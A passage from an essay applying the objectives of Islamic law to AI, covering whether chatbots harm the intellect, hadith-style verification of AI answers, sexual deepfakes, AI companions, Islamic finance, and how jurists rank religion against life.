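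A jurist could reasonably conclude, under any rule that takes severity into account, that the evidence justifies precautions that impose little burden, such as independent tests and prompt reports of incidents. Whether the evidence also justifies a ban on more powerful models depends on the estimates of the risk and on what people would lose under the ban. The jurist will need to review any decision often, because if limited capability is the main reason the risk is low, each more capable model weakens that reason.

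## Protecting the intellect: from wine to machine-made belief

Weighing a danger requires the ability to reason and to tell good evidence from bad. Islamic law counts the intellect (*'aql*) among the five goods it protects, and several Muslim writers now argue that AI threatens it, either by doing people's thinking for them or by giving them false information. If they are right, epistemic harm directly violates one of the law's objectives. Most discussions of protecting the intellect start from the ban on wine.

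### Why the intellect is on the list

Islamic law binds only people who can understand its commands. According to a well-known hadith, the pen that records people's deeds writes nothing against a sleeper until he wakes, a child until he grows up, or an insane person until he recovers. Someone who loses his reason is no longer obliged to pray and cannot make a valid contract. Thaib, Andriyaldi and Rosita (2025), in *The Interface of Maqashid al-Shariah with Human Cognitive Capacity and AI Innovation*, cite al-Shatibi for the view that the intellect is the basis of legal obligation. They conclude that handing moral decisions to machines undermines that obligation, because a machine has no will or intention and cannot answer for what it decides.

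According to the IIIT study, al-Shatibi held that people must preserve the essential goods, including reason, whether they want to or not. A man who gets drunk alone therefore does wrong even if he harms nobody else. Similarly, a student's willingness to let a chatbot do the thinking does not settle whether doing so is permissible.

### From wine to heroin

The Qur'an first told believers not to pray while drunk (4:43) and later told them to avoid wine altogether (5:90). Jurists rule on other substances by analogy (*qiyas*), which Atiq (2018), in *Hashīsh*, breaks down into four parts. The original case, wine, has a ruling in the texts, and the new case, such as a narcotic, has none. The jurist identifies the effective cause (*'illa*), the feature of the original case that gives rise to its ruling, which for wine is intoxication. If the narcotic also intoxicates, the prohibition extends to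 it. Kamali, in *Principles of Islamic Jurisprudence*, finds the cause in the texts, since the verse about prayer mentions drunkenness and the Prophet said that "every intoxicant is khamr [wine] and every khamr is forbidden".

A ruling's effective cause differs from its objective. Attia's *Towards Realization of the Intents of Islamic Law* quotes Ibn Ashur's distinction between an easily observed feature, such as the capacity to intoxicate, and the broader purpose behind it, such as preserving reason. A judge can see whether a drink makes people drunk, but not how much it has impaired each drinker's judgment, so the ruling is based on the feature he can see. Chatbots don't intoxicate, so a strict analogy with wine fails. Anyone who wants to bring AI under this objective has to argue from the purpose, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

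Jurists disagreed even about drinks and drugs. Most forbid a single sip of anything that intoxicates in quantity. Early Hanafis applied that rule to grape wine, but for many other drinks they forbade only the amount that makes a person drunk. In *al-Furuq*, al-Qarafi thought that hashish corrupts the mind without intoxicating it, and he concluded, as Atiq explains, that it does not invalidate prayer as wine does. He also allowed people to take opium and similar substances in amounts too small to affect the mind or the senses. Some other jurists treated hashish as an intoxicant, whether raw or cooked. Ibn Ashur defined protecting the intellect more simply, as keeping people's minds from anything that disorders them, and he wanted to stop the spread of hashish, opium, morphine, cocaine and heroin as well as alcohol.

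If AI harms the mind at all, it fits al-Qarafi's category of substances that corrupt the mind better than it fits the category of wine. Under the majority rule on wine, asking a chatbot one question would be as wrong as taking one sip, a position nobody defends. Under al-Qarafi's rule, people could use AI up to the point where it began to impair them, and a jurist would need evidence of where that point lies.

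### The duty to learn

Under the law, people should also develop their minds. By the usual account, the first words revealed to Muhammad were a command to read or recite, followed by a reminder that God taught people by the pen what they did not know (96:1–5). A popular hadith, whose chains of transmission critics have long disputed, makes seeking knowledge a duty for every Muslim. Al-Ghazali held that everyone must learn what their own religious obligations require, while learning medicine and arithmetic is a communal duty.

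Mustapha, Kamaruddin and Che Haron (2025), in *An Overview of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Issues*, infer that AI serves the intellect when it helps students understand more and harms the intellect when students use it to avoid studying. They rank AI as a need, because people lived without it for most of history, and the pursuit of knowledge as a necessity, which takes priority when the two conflict. Their evidence that AI does harm is weak. Of the 67 University of Malaya students they surveyed, 95.5 percent relied on AI in their studies and 82.1 percent used ChatGPT, but the survey did not measure what the students learned. At one point they cite a study of Covid-19's psychological effects on college students to support the claim that heavy reliance on AI weakens critical thinking.

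### Whether AI damages the intellect, idles it or deceives it

In *Maqasid Syariah dan Krisis Akal di Balik Kecanggihan AI* (2026), published on a blog platform run by the Indonesian newspaper Republika, Nazilaa Sakinaa describes a student who types one request into ChatGPT, copies out the answer, and gets a good grade for five minutes' work. Sakinaa says the student did no thinking that evening. But the student left their mind unused without damaging it and, unlike a drunk student, could still have reasoned well about other things that evening. To the objection that people once said the same about calculators, Sakinaa answers that a chatbot composes the argument itself. That is a real difference, but one essay doesn't destroy the ability to reason. The harm depends on whether years of using chatbots this way leave the student unable to reason, and only studies of students can show that.

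Al-Shatibi's rule on proxies is a better objection to what the student did. According to the IIIT study, he let one person act for another only if the act would still achieve its purpose. An agent can sign a contract for a merchant, because the goods change hands either way, but cannot pray in the merchant's place, because prayer is meant to change the person who prays. Al-Shatibi was not writing about homework, but by the same reasoning a chatbot cannot serve as a student's proxy in writing an essay, because the essay's purpose is its effect on the student who writes it. A chatbot can write a shop's notice about opening hours, because the notice informs customers equally well whoever drafts it.

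Suppose a chatbot confidently tells a woman that she can safely take two medicines together, and she falls seriously ill. Her reasoning may have been sound, though it started from a false premise. The chatbot deceived her but did not damage her intellect. Similarly, when a judge believes lying witnesses, classical law blames the witnesses and does not treat the judge as having lost his reason. The woman's case belongs more naturally under the protection of life, and false investment advice under the protection of property. AbuTaleb and colleagues discuss AI's invented verses and hadiths mainly as a threat to religion. The protection of the intellect adds little in such cases unless the user stops checking answers altogether, because she is then also failing to use her judgment.

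The hardest case is a public that cannot tell forged recordings from genuine ones. People might believe a forged video of one minister taking a bribe, then see another minister dismiss a genuine video as a forgery. Each viewer can reason as well as ever but has nothing reliable to reason from. At first the forgeries deceive people, and later many may stop using their judgment because it no longer helps them tell what is true. This case comes closest to what Ibn Ashur feared. He wrote that a disordered mind in one person does limited harm, but that disorder in the minds of a whole community is a "total and devastating evil". He was thinking of drink and drugs, but a confused public might run its affairs about as badly as an intoxicated one.

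### Whether "intellect" means more than sanity

A critic can object that none of these people has lost what the jurists meant by intellect. In law, *'aql* is the minimum that makes a person responsible, and a sane adult has it however gullible he is. The student still owes his prayers, and the woman who trusted the chatbot can still sell her house. Al-Ghazali derived the protection of the intellect from the punishment for drinking, which has nothing to do with critical thinking. Al-Shatibi's examples of what sustains the intellect were food, drink, clothing and shelter, the same things that sustain life. The writers who added learning mostly came later.

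One reply is that the word has always had wider meanings. In his *Revival of the Religious Sciences*, al-Ghazali distinguished four, from the innate capacity that separates people from animals to the ability to foresee consequences and restrain one's desires. Ibn al-Qayyim (d. 1350) separated innate reason from acquired reason, which develops from it. Dar al-Ifta's *Reason and Revelation in Islamic Thought* quotes an Arabic dictionary whose definition includes the ability to tell truth from falsehood. But legal terms are often narrower than ordinary ones, so these definitions don't show what jurists had in mind when they ranked the intellect with life.

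Attia's reply is better because it doesn't depend on the word. He renames the objective "consideration for the mind" and includes developing and using the mind as well as preserving it. On his account, preserving it means avoiding drugs, but also superstition, blind imitation of one's forebears, and media that brainwash their audience. Thaib and colleagues likewise include the quality and freedom of thought. By this standard the student has failed to use his mind, and a government that built a chatbot to spread propaganda would be attacking its citizens' minds. But Attia's list of things to avoid also includes arrogance and obstinacy, and if every stubborn person violates a necessity of the law, the rank of necessity doesn't mean much.

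The three ranks offer a way to resolve this disagreement that neither side seems to have used. Sanity is a necessity, as the classical jurists held. For an individual, skill in weighing evidence is usually a need, since people get by without it but suffer more hardship and make more mistakes. A jurist can then count AI's effect on that skill as a harm under this objective without treating it as equal to the loss of sanity.

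### Treating a chatbot like a transmitter of hadith

To guard against falsehoods, AbuTaleb and colleagues want Muslims to treat AI output as early scholars treated reported sayings of the Prophet. When forged sayings spread in early Muslim cities such as Kufa, in Iraq, scholars started from doubt and believed transmitters only once they had shown they were reliable. AbuTaleb and colleagues put the burden of proof on the person who uses the AI output, not on the audience, and cite the Qur'anic command that people produce their proof if they are truthful (2:111). Mustapha and colleagues also make verification (*tabayyun*) the first of five principles for students who use AI.

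Each hadith comes with a chain of the people who passed it on. Critics asked whether each transmitter was honest, had an accurate memory, and could have met the person he claimed to have heard. They tested his memory by comparing his reports with those of his teacher's other pupils. Sometimes they fed him false reports to see whether he would accept them. In a famous story, scholars in Baghdad tested al-Bukhari by reciting a hundred hadiths with their chains switched. He said he did not recognize any of them, then matched each one to its correct chain.

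The tests of memory carry over well to language models, because a tester can ask a model thousands of questions in a day. When Elmahjub and colleagues asked models questions with false assumptions built in, they were in effect repeating the Baghdad test, and most of the models failed it often. If a transmitter's memory failed in old age, the critics accepted only what he had taught before then. A grade for a model should likewise apply only to the version that was tested, though this works only if the company announces when it changes the model.

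Other parts of the method do not apply well to AI. A transmitter had to be a person of upright character, and a model has no character in that sense, so a strict critic would reject every model. Making the user responsible for checking avoids this problem, and it has support in a hadith that it is enough of a lie for a man to repeat everything he hears. The chain of transmission is a bigger problem, because a model that answers from memory blends countless texts and has no chain to examine. A system that looks up documents can name its source, but the user still has to open the source and check that it supports the answer. Agreement is also weaker evidence for AI answers than for hadith. A hadith gained strength when independent chains agreed, but three chatbots that learned from the same websites may all repeat the same mistake.

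Unlike the hadith critics, who could not go back and ask the Prophet what he had said, chatbot users can often check an answer with someone who knows the subject. The woman with the two medicines, for example, can ask a pharmacist.

Chatbot users cannot check everything. Verifying twenty answers a day, at five minutes each, would take an hour and forty minutes. Among early Muslims, a few specialists investigated the transmitters of hadith, and everyone else relied on their grades. The Qur'anic verse that commands verification is about news from a wicked person (49:6), and many jurists inferred that people may accept an upright person's report without further checks. Hadith criticism therefore began with suspicion but ended with graded trust. AbuTaleb and colleagues reject "calibrated trust" because it assumes that a source is reliable until errors appear, and they recommend "calibrated skepticism"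 instead. But the two approaches seem to differ little once someone has tested the transmitter or model.

They report no test of whether their remedy changes what people do. They cite research on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's answer uncritically) that found fluent answers make users reluctant to check. If that is right, published grades for each model, or a system that declines to answer when unsure, may achieve more than sermons on verification.

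Suspicion alone is also a poor defense against forged evidence. Suppose a hundred videos of officials taking bribes circulate, twenty of them are genuine, and nobody can tell which. People who believe them all will wrong eighty innocent officials, and people who doubt them all will leave twenty corrupt ones in office. They need a way to tell the videos apart. Cameras could, for example, attach a tamper-proof record of when each video was filmed and of any later editing, much like the chain of transmission attached to a hadith.

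### The evidence on false answers and weaker reasoning

Suppose two language models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Of the other 40, the first model guesses wrongly on 20 and the second on 4, and both decline to answer the rest. How often a model misleads its users therefore depends on how often it declines to answer as well as on how much it knows.

AbuTaleb and colleagues say language models state falsehoods confidently because they are designed to produce plausible text rather than true text. But models differ in how well they decline to answer when they should, and in Atif and colleagues' tests the model with the most accurate rulings was not the best at declining. Confident guessing therefore seems to depend partly on how a company builds its model, which makes the company easier to hold responsible. Such tests don't show whether people believe the guesses or whether anyone's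 reasoning has grown weaker.

Muslim writers who claim that relying on AI weakens the intellect draw mostly on surveys and opinions. Besides their own survey, Mustapha and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Nguyen Quynh Hoa for the claim that many students depend too much on AI to write and paraphrase in English. Its subtitle describes it as opinion from teachers, administrators and policymakers. Sakinaa mentions surveys at several Indonesian campuses that found a sharp rise in the use of AI for coursework and even theses, and says schoolteachers complain that their pupils find it increasingly hard to write essays without a chatbot. The teachers may be right, but a pupil who struggles without a chatbot may have lost a skill, may never have learned it, or may just resent doing work that a machine does in seconds.

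Chatbots also differ from drugs in that their effect probably depends on what the student asks them to do. Heroin endangers anyone who takes it. A student still gets practice if a chatbot explains one proof and she works out the next one alone, but not if it writes both. Al-Shatibi's rule about proxies gives a jurist enough reason to tell students not to hand in essays that a chatbot wrote. The jurist would need better evidence than surveys and complaints to tell them to avoid chatbots altogether.

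To show that AI weakens reasoning itself, researchers would have to randomly assign students to study with or without it for a year or more, then give them all unfamiliar problems to solve without it. If the students who had studied with AI did much worse, that would be a reason to move AI toward al-Qarafi's category of things that corrupt the mind.

### Whether a whole society could lose its judgment

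Ibn Ashur defined necessities as the things without which a community's order collapses. He specified that he meant degeneration, not extinction, but added that some kinds of degeneration could eventually end the community through civil strife or conquest. So a general loss of judgment could count as a harm at this level even if it killed nobody directly. Courts need judges who can assess testimony, and patients need doctors who can tell a real drug trial from a fabricated one. Without such people, a society could not protect life or property for long.

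One objection is that most people have never judged most things for themselves. Classical law lets laypeople follow a scholar's opinion, and al-Ghazali thought the world would be ruined if everyone had to become a jurist. People who rely on chatbots for most questions are not necessarily worse off than people who rely on doctors and muftis, and may be better off if the chatbots are more accurate. The danger to the community comes when too few people can check the chatbots, or when the public cannot tell who those people are.

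The Prophet describes something similar in a hadith that al-Bukhari and Muslim both record. God removes knowledge by taking the scholars, rather than by snatching it from people's hearts, until people turn to ignorant leaders who answer questions without knowledge and lead everyone astray. By al-Juwayni's reasoning about trade, skill in checking evidence is a need for one person and a necessity for the community, so keeping enough skilled people would be a communal duty.

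AI could erode that skill without doing much harm to any one person. Each generation of doctors or engineers might learn slightly less than the one before, because machines did slightly more of the work. The decline would be hard to reverse, since few people would be left with the skill to notice it. Surveys of how many students use AI cannot show whether this is happening.

Ibn Ashur gives an example of leaders who acted before a loss of this kind occurred. After many people who knew the Qur'an by heart died in the battle of Yamama, Umar feared that parts of it would be lost if more of them died, and proposed collecting it in writing. Abu Bakr, the first caliph, hesitated because the Prophet had not done so, but Umar persuaded him that it was good. No text required this, and many reciters were still alive. A medical school that made its students pass some examinations without AI would take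 a similar precaution on a much smaller scale.

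## Religion, family and property, and which objective comes first

Almost every list of what AI could damage includes life and intellect in some form. Secular lists cover the other three objectives (religion, lineage and property) less evenly. The AI Risk Repository, which researchers at MIT and elsewhere published in 2024, sorts risks from dozens of frameworks into seven domains. It includes lost jobs, sexual deepfakes, emotional dependence on chatbots and the devaluing of creative work, but has no category for loss of religious faith. A jurist who wants to protect religion has to add that harm and decide how much weight to give it relative to the others.

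### Loss of faith and devotion to machines

Most official rulings on AI and religion, including those on AI-issued fatwas, protect the sources of belief. According to Aaj TV's *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026), Dar al-Ifta forbids Muslims to rely entirely on tools such as ChatGPT to interpret the Qur'an, because the tools might expose it to conjecture and error. Indonesia's Ulema Council announced a "digital jihad" in July 2026 to warn people against learning religion from AI without a teacher. The Indonesian news report *MUI Canangkan Jihad Digital* (2026) adds that the campaign stresses the *sanad*, the chain of teachers through which religious knowledge is passed down. These measures help people who want to learn about Islam avoid learning it wrongly, but they do little for someone who is losing interest in it.

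People could lose their faith without hearing anything false. A man who used to pray when he was afraid might start talking to a chatbot instead, and find that this is enough. The fiqh academy's ban on AI that insults religion would not apply, because no insult is involved. Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues (2023) found some evidence of a wider effect. In data on more than 3 million people, religion had declined more where people were more exposed to robots and AI. But places that automate early differ in many other ways, and most of the data predates chatbots.

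Chaudhary warns that the "empty vocalisations" of AI systems are leading some enthusiasts to venerate machines, as the Israelites venerated the golden calf. Worshipping anything besides God is the gravest sin in Islam, so if he is right, this harm ranks very high. But enthusiasm for a technology is seldom worship, and one Qur'anic argument against the calf, that it could not answer the Israelites (7:148, 20:89), doesn't apply to a chatbot, which does answer. A jurist would do better to look at what people ask of a chatbot, because asking it to forgive one's sins comes close to worship in a way that asking for a recipe does not.

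### Sexual deepfakes and artificial companions

Besides the survival of the species, protecting lineage covers family life and chastity, and many jurists attach the protection of honor to it.

Moharram, a jurist at al-Azhar, asks in *استخدامات الذكاء الاصطناعي (AI) استخدام تقنية التزييف العميق (Deepfake) في قذف الغير* (2022) whether someone who puts a woman's face on a pornographic film has committed *qadhf*, a false accusation of adultery, for which the Qur'an prescribes eighty lashes (24:4). He describes young men who did this to girls they knew and then blackmailed them for money or sex. Some of the girls killed themselves. Jurists have long discussed whether hints, gestures and writing can count as *qadhf*, and a convincing film is a clearer accusation than a hint. But a film labeled as fake humiliates the woman it shows without accusing her of adultery, so the rule on *qadhf* covers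 only part of the harm.

In *Preventing AI Deepfake Abuse*, written in December 2025, Wisnu Uriawan and five colleagues at an Islamic state university in Bandung, Indonesia, start from honor. They count it as a sixth objective, as Ibn al-Subki did, and say that deepfakes also threaten life because of the trauma victims suffer. They base their conclusions on a literature review of ten publications, which remained from an initial 44 after they removed duplicates and any that were irrelevant, unobtainable or weak.

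They recommend that Indonesia amend its law on electronic information to recognize damage to a victim's reputation and mental health, and help restore the victim's good name. They also recommend that developers submit generative models to ethical audits and add watermarks that users cannot remove, and that schools teach pupils to verify what they see before sharing it.

The legal change looks the most useful. Uriawan and colleagues blame most deepfake abuse on poor digital literacy, but a blackmailer knows that his film is fake. Verification and watermarks can stop other people from believing it, but they don't undo the humiliation. The legal change also doesn't need a religious argument. In 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. Uriawan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their framework and that laws protecting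 honor could turn into censorship. For example, a minister filmed taking a real bribe could complain that the video damages his honor.

Artificial companions may harm a family even when nobody is slandered or deceived. A secular list of AI risks would count a man's dependence on a chatbot as a harm to him. Attia's objectives for the family, which Yusuf sets out, include affection and compassion between its members, as well as offspring and parentage. By that standard, a husband who confides only in a chatbot may be harming his marriage even if he is content.

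*Creating an AI-generated video of a deceased person*, a ruling from Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, suggests how a mufti might approach AI companions. A programmer had asked about a client who wanted a video re-creating an incident he had shared with his late father. Dar Al-Ifta allows such a video if it shows the father speaking and moving as he usually did and the client wants comfort. It forbids the video if the client wants to deny the death or renew his grief, or if the father appears to say things he never said.

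A chatbot that improvised in a dead husband's voice would break the last condition almost every time it spoke. A companion with an invented persona misrepresents nobody, so whether it is permissible would depend mainly on its purpose and effect. It might be lawful for a widower who has no one to talk to and unlawful for a man avoiding his wife. This is sensible advice for users, but developers would find it hard to follow because they rarely know why someone wants a companion.

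### Copied work, lost jobs and hidden interest

In its resolution on AI, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy refers to its 1988 Resolution 43 on moral rights, which recognizes that the rights of authors and inventors have financial value and forbids violating them. Resolution 43 gives a novelist grounds to object when a company trains a model on her books without permission. The company could reply that a student who learns from a thousand novels owes their authors only the price of the books. That reply fails if the company used pirated copies, because learning from stolen books doesn't excuse the theft, and it is weaker if the model reproduces long passages. Neither resolution settles the case of a company that bought every book and whose model copies none of them.

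Secular lists usually treat job losses as a matter of income and inequality. If Ghaly is right that work is good for people in itself, replacing their income is only part of the remedy. The Shafi'i jurist al-Nawawi (d. 1277) held that a poor craftsman should receive enough zakat, the obligatory alms, to buy the tools of his trade, even if they are expensive. By analogy, a zakat fund could retrain a translator who has lost her clients to AI, as well as helping to feed her. Retraining would not work if AI took over her new trade too.

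Islamic finance adds two harms that a secular regulator might not look for, interest and *gharar*, which is excessive uncertainty about what the parties to a contract are exchanging. Zulkepli, Harun and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Finance*, report a concern that unpredictable AI decisions could introduce gharar into leases and *murabaha* sales. In a murabaha sale, a bank might buy a car for $20,000 and resell it to a customer for $23,000, payable over three years.

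Whether AI makes such a sale uncertain depends on when the algorithm sets the price. If it sets the markup before the customer signs, the customer knows the price, even if nobody can explain how the algorithm chose it. If it can keep changing the price afterward, the customer signs without knowing what they will owe. If it adds a late-payment charge that the bank keeps, most jurists would call the charge interest. A bank should therefore restrict what its software can change after the sale.

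Zulkepli and colleagues also describe software that scans documents for interest and gharar. It could find a forbidden clause that a human reviewer missed, but scholars would have to keep checking the software. *Financial applications of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter listed by Hamad Bin Khalifa University, calls for continuous review because the applications keep changing.

### The classical orders

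Comparing these harms with a threat to life requires a view of which objective comes first. Al-Ghazali's order, which starts with religion and life, became the most widely accepted. But the classical jurists reached no consensus on the order, according to Attia's survey in *Towards Realization of the Intents of Islamic Law*.

| Jurist | Order in which he lists the objectives |
|---|---|
| Al-Ghazali (d. 1111) | Religion, life, intellect, progeny, property |
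| Al-Razi (d. 1210), in one passage | Life, property, lineage, religion, intellect |
| Al-Amidi (d. 1233), in one passage | Religion, life, progeny, intellect, property |
| Al-Qarafi (d. 1285) | Life, religion, progeny, intellect, property |
| Al-Baydawi (d. 1286) | Life, religion, intellect, property, progeny |
| Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328) | Life, property, honor, intellect, religion |
| Al-Shatibi (d. 1388) | Religion, life, then the other three in varying orders |

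Jurists did not always list the objectives in order of priority. Al-Zarkashi (d. 1392) put religion fourth in one list, yet he argued that spiritual interests should prevail over worldly ones because they lead to eternal happiness. Al-Razi changed his order from one passage to another, and most jurists gave no reasons for theirs.

Al-Amidi ranked life above intellect because a dead person has lost both, while a drunk person recovers. This reasoning makes sense for drunkenness, but it would not apply to a permanent loss of judgment. Attia thinks many jurists put intellect low on the list because they were thinking only of intoxication. If so, their rankings are a poor guide for weighing what AI might do to a whole society's reasoning.

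### Whether religion or life comes first

Al-Amidi argued that religion comes first because it leads to eternal happiness, and the other goods exist for its sake. He cited the verse in which God says He created jinn and human beings only to worship Him (51:56). Others point to jihad, in which the law requires Muslims to risk their lives for their religion.

Al-Amidi also set out the opposing case at length. It holds that protecting religion is a right of God, while protecting life is a right of human beings. Because people suffer when their rights are neglected and God loses nothing when His are, the rights of human beings should prevail. Several rulings seem to support this. A traveler may shorten prayers, a worshipper must break off praying to save someone from drowning, and people may miss the Friday prayer to protect their property. According to a passage translated in IslamQA's *The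 five necessities and the difference of opinion*, the early Hanafi jurist Abu Yusuf even let a worshipper interrupt a prayer to stop the theft of a single dirham.

Al-Amidi replied that these rulings put life or property ahead of particular religious duties, which are the branches of religion, and leave its root intact. Someone who interrupts a prayer still believes in God and can pray later. His reply explains the rulings well. They show that life can outrank a prayer, but not that it outranks religion as a whole.

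A Muslim who must renounce Islam or die is a harder case. The Qur'an excuses someone who renounces it under compulsion while his heart remains firm in faith (16:106). Al-Ghazali listed religion first, but he explained this permission on the grounds that the ban on bloodshed is more serious than the ban on uttering disbelief. Ibn Abd al-Salam, however, pointed out that nobody can compel disbelief in the heart. The threatened man renounces Islam only in words and keeps his faith, so al-Amidi's distinction can cover this case too.

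*The Jurisprudence of Priorities between the Two Necessities*, a 2025 article, describes the permission to declare disbelief under threat of death as a concession, an exception to the general priority of religion. The man may declare disbelief to save his life, but he may also refuse and die. Most jurists required a starving man to eat pork if he needed it to survive, so the law seems to treat a declaration of disbelief as more serious than a forbidden meal.

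The modern scholar Ahmad al-Rifayah puts life first for the individual and religion first for the Muslim community. Ali Jumah, a former grand mufti of Egypt, separates religion itself from a person's own piety, which he ranks below life and intellect. IslamQA, a conservative question-and-answer website, says the well-known view puts religion first, but it accepts that there is good evidence for putting life first.

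### Rank, scope and certainty

The order of the five goods is only one of the rules for resolving conflicts. As Zulkepli and colleagues explain, al-Buti also compared interests by their rank, how many people they affect, and how certain they are. A necessity outranks a need, even if the need belongs to a higher objective. This is why a drowning person's life comes before finishing a prayer on time. But an interest is not a necessity just because it concerns life, and al-Shatibi noted that a scratch is not as serious as an amputation.

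Public interests outrank private ones of the same kind. Abu Hanifa generally refused to restrict how sane adults conducted their affairs, but he made an exception for ignorant doctors, because the public's safety mattered more than a doctor's freedom to practice. By the same reasoning, a government could close a profitable service that makes sexual deepfakes. The rule also applies to the case of the minister who took a bribe. Even if his honor is a necessity, the public's interest in honest government is a good reason to let people see the genuine video.

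### A system that saves lives and weakens belief

Suppose an AI medical adviser saves 20,000 lives a year in a Muslim country of 40 million people. Its users also start taking their fears and moral questions to it instead of praying, and 200,000 more people stop believing in God each year. After twenty years, the system has saved 400,000 lives, and 4 million more people have lost their faith. A jurist would first look for a way to keep the medical advice and remove the effect on belief, but suppose engineers have tried this and failed, and good studies have confirmed both effects.

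| View | If people pray less but still believe | If many people stop believing |
|---|---|---|
| Religion first in every respect | Forbid | Forbid |
| The root of religion first, then life, then religion's branches | Allow | Forbid |
| Life first for individuals, religion first for the community | Allow | Forbid if the community could lose its religion |
| Life first | Allow | Allow, but try to limit the loss of faith |

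If eternal happiness depends on faith, a jurist who puts religion first can argue that saving any number of earthly lives cannot make up for one lost soul. But the same reasoning would also rule out universities, foreign travel and prosperity if any of them led even a few people to stop believing. It also overlooks the religious value of saving lives, since many of the people saved would go on worshipping for decades, and an unbeliever who survives may still come to believe.

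The argument from God's forbearance doesn't settle the case in favor of life either, because on Muslim belief the 200,000 people who abandon their faith may lose a great deal even if God loses nothing. A better argument for allowing the system is that a ban would sacrifice patients who, unlike martyrs, never agreed to risk death for religion. They would die so that other people might keep their faith. Nobody is forcing the users to stop believing, and the country could respond by teaching religion better.

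The root and the branches are also hard to separate when faith declines slowly. Someone might stop attending the Friday prayer, then stop praying at home, and only years later notice that he no longer believes. Al-Rifayah's approach has a similar difficulty, because each patient has a good reason to use the system but their combined use threatens the community. A cautious jurist could allow the system at first, require the government to track its effect on religious life, and reconsider if Islam was at risk of disappearing from the country. On this view, four million people losing their faith would be a grave harm, but 36 million others could still practice the religion.

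### Agreement with people who do not share the premise

A secular health minister who accepted every figure in the example would probably still approve the system rather than ban it, because she does not believe that eternal happiness depends on faith. More medical trials would not resolve her disagreement with the jurist. A devout Christian might share the jurist's concern about unbelief, but the two would disagree if the system were leading Muslims to become Christians.

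Most disputes about AI don't depend on which objective comes first. A Muslim who puts religion first and an atheist can both oppose deepfake blackmail or hidden charges in a car loan. Both can also oppose a system that might kill everyone, since extinction would leave nobody to practice a religion. Governments could sign a treaty against such systems without agreeing on the order of the objectives.

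Jurists and secular regulators would find it harder to agree on AI that protects faith by restricting what people can read or ask. A rule against chatbots that manipulate people's religious beliefs could appeal to both, since secular supporters could defend it as protecting personal freedom. But that rule would not cover a chatbot that honestly answered a question about the history of the Qur'an and left the user with doubts. A jurist who puts religion first might want to restrict that answer, while a secular regulator would have no reason to.
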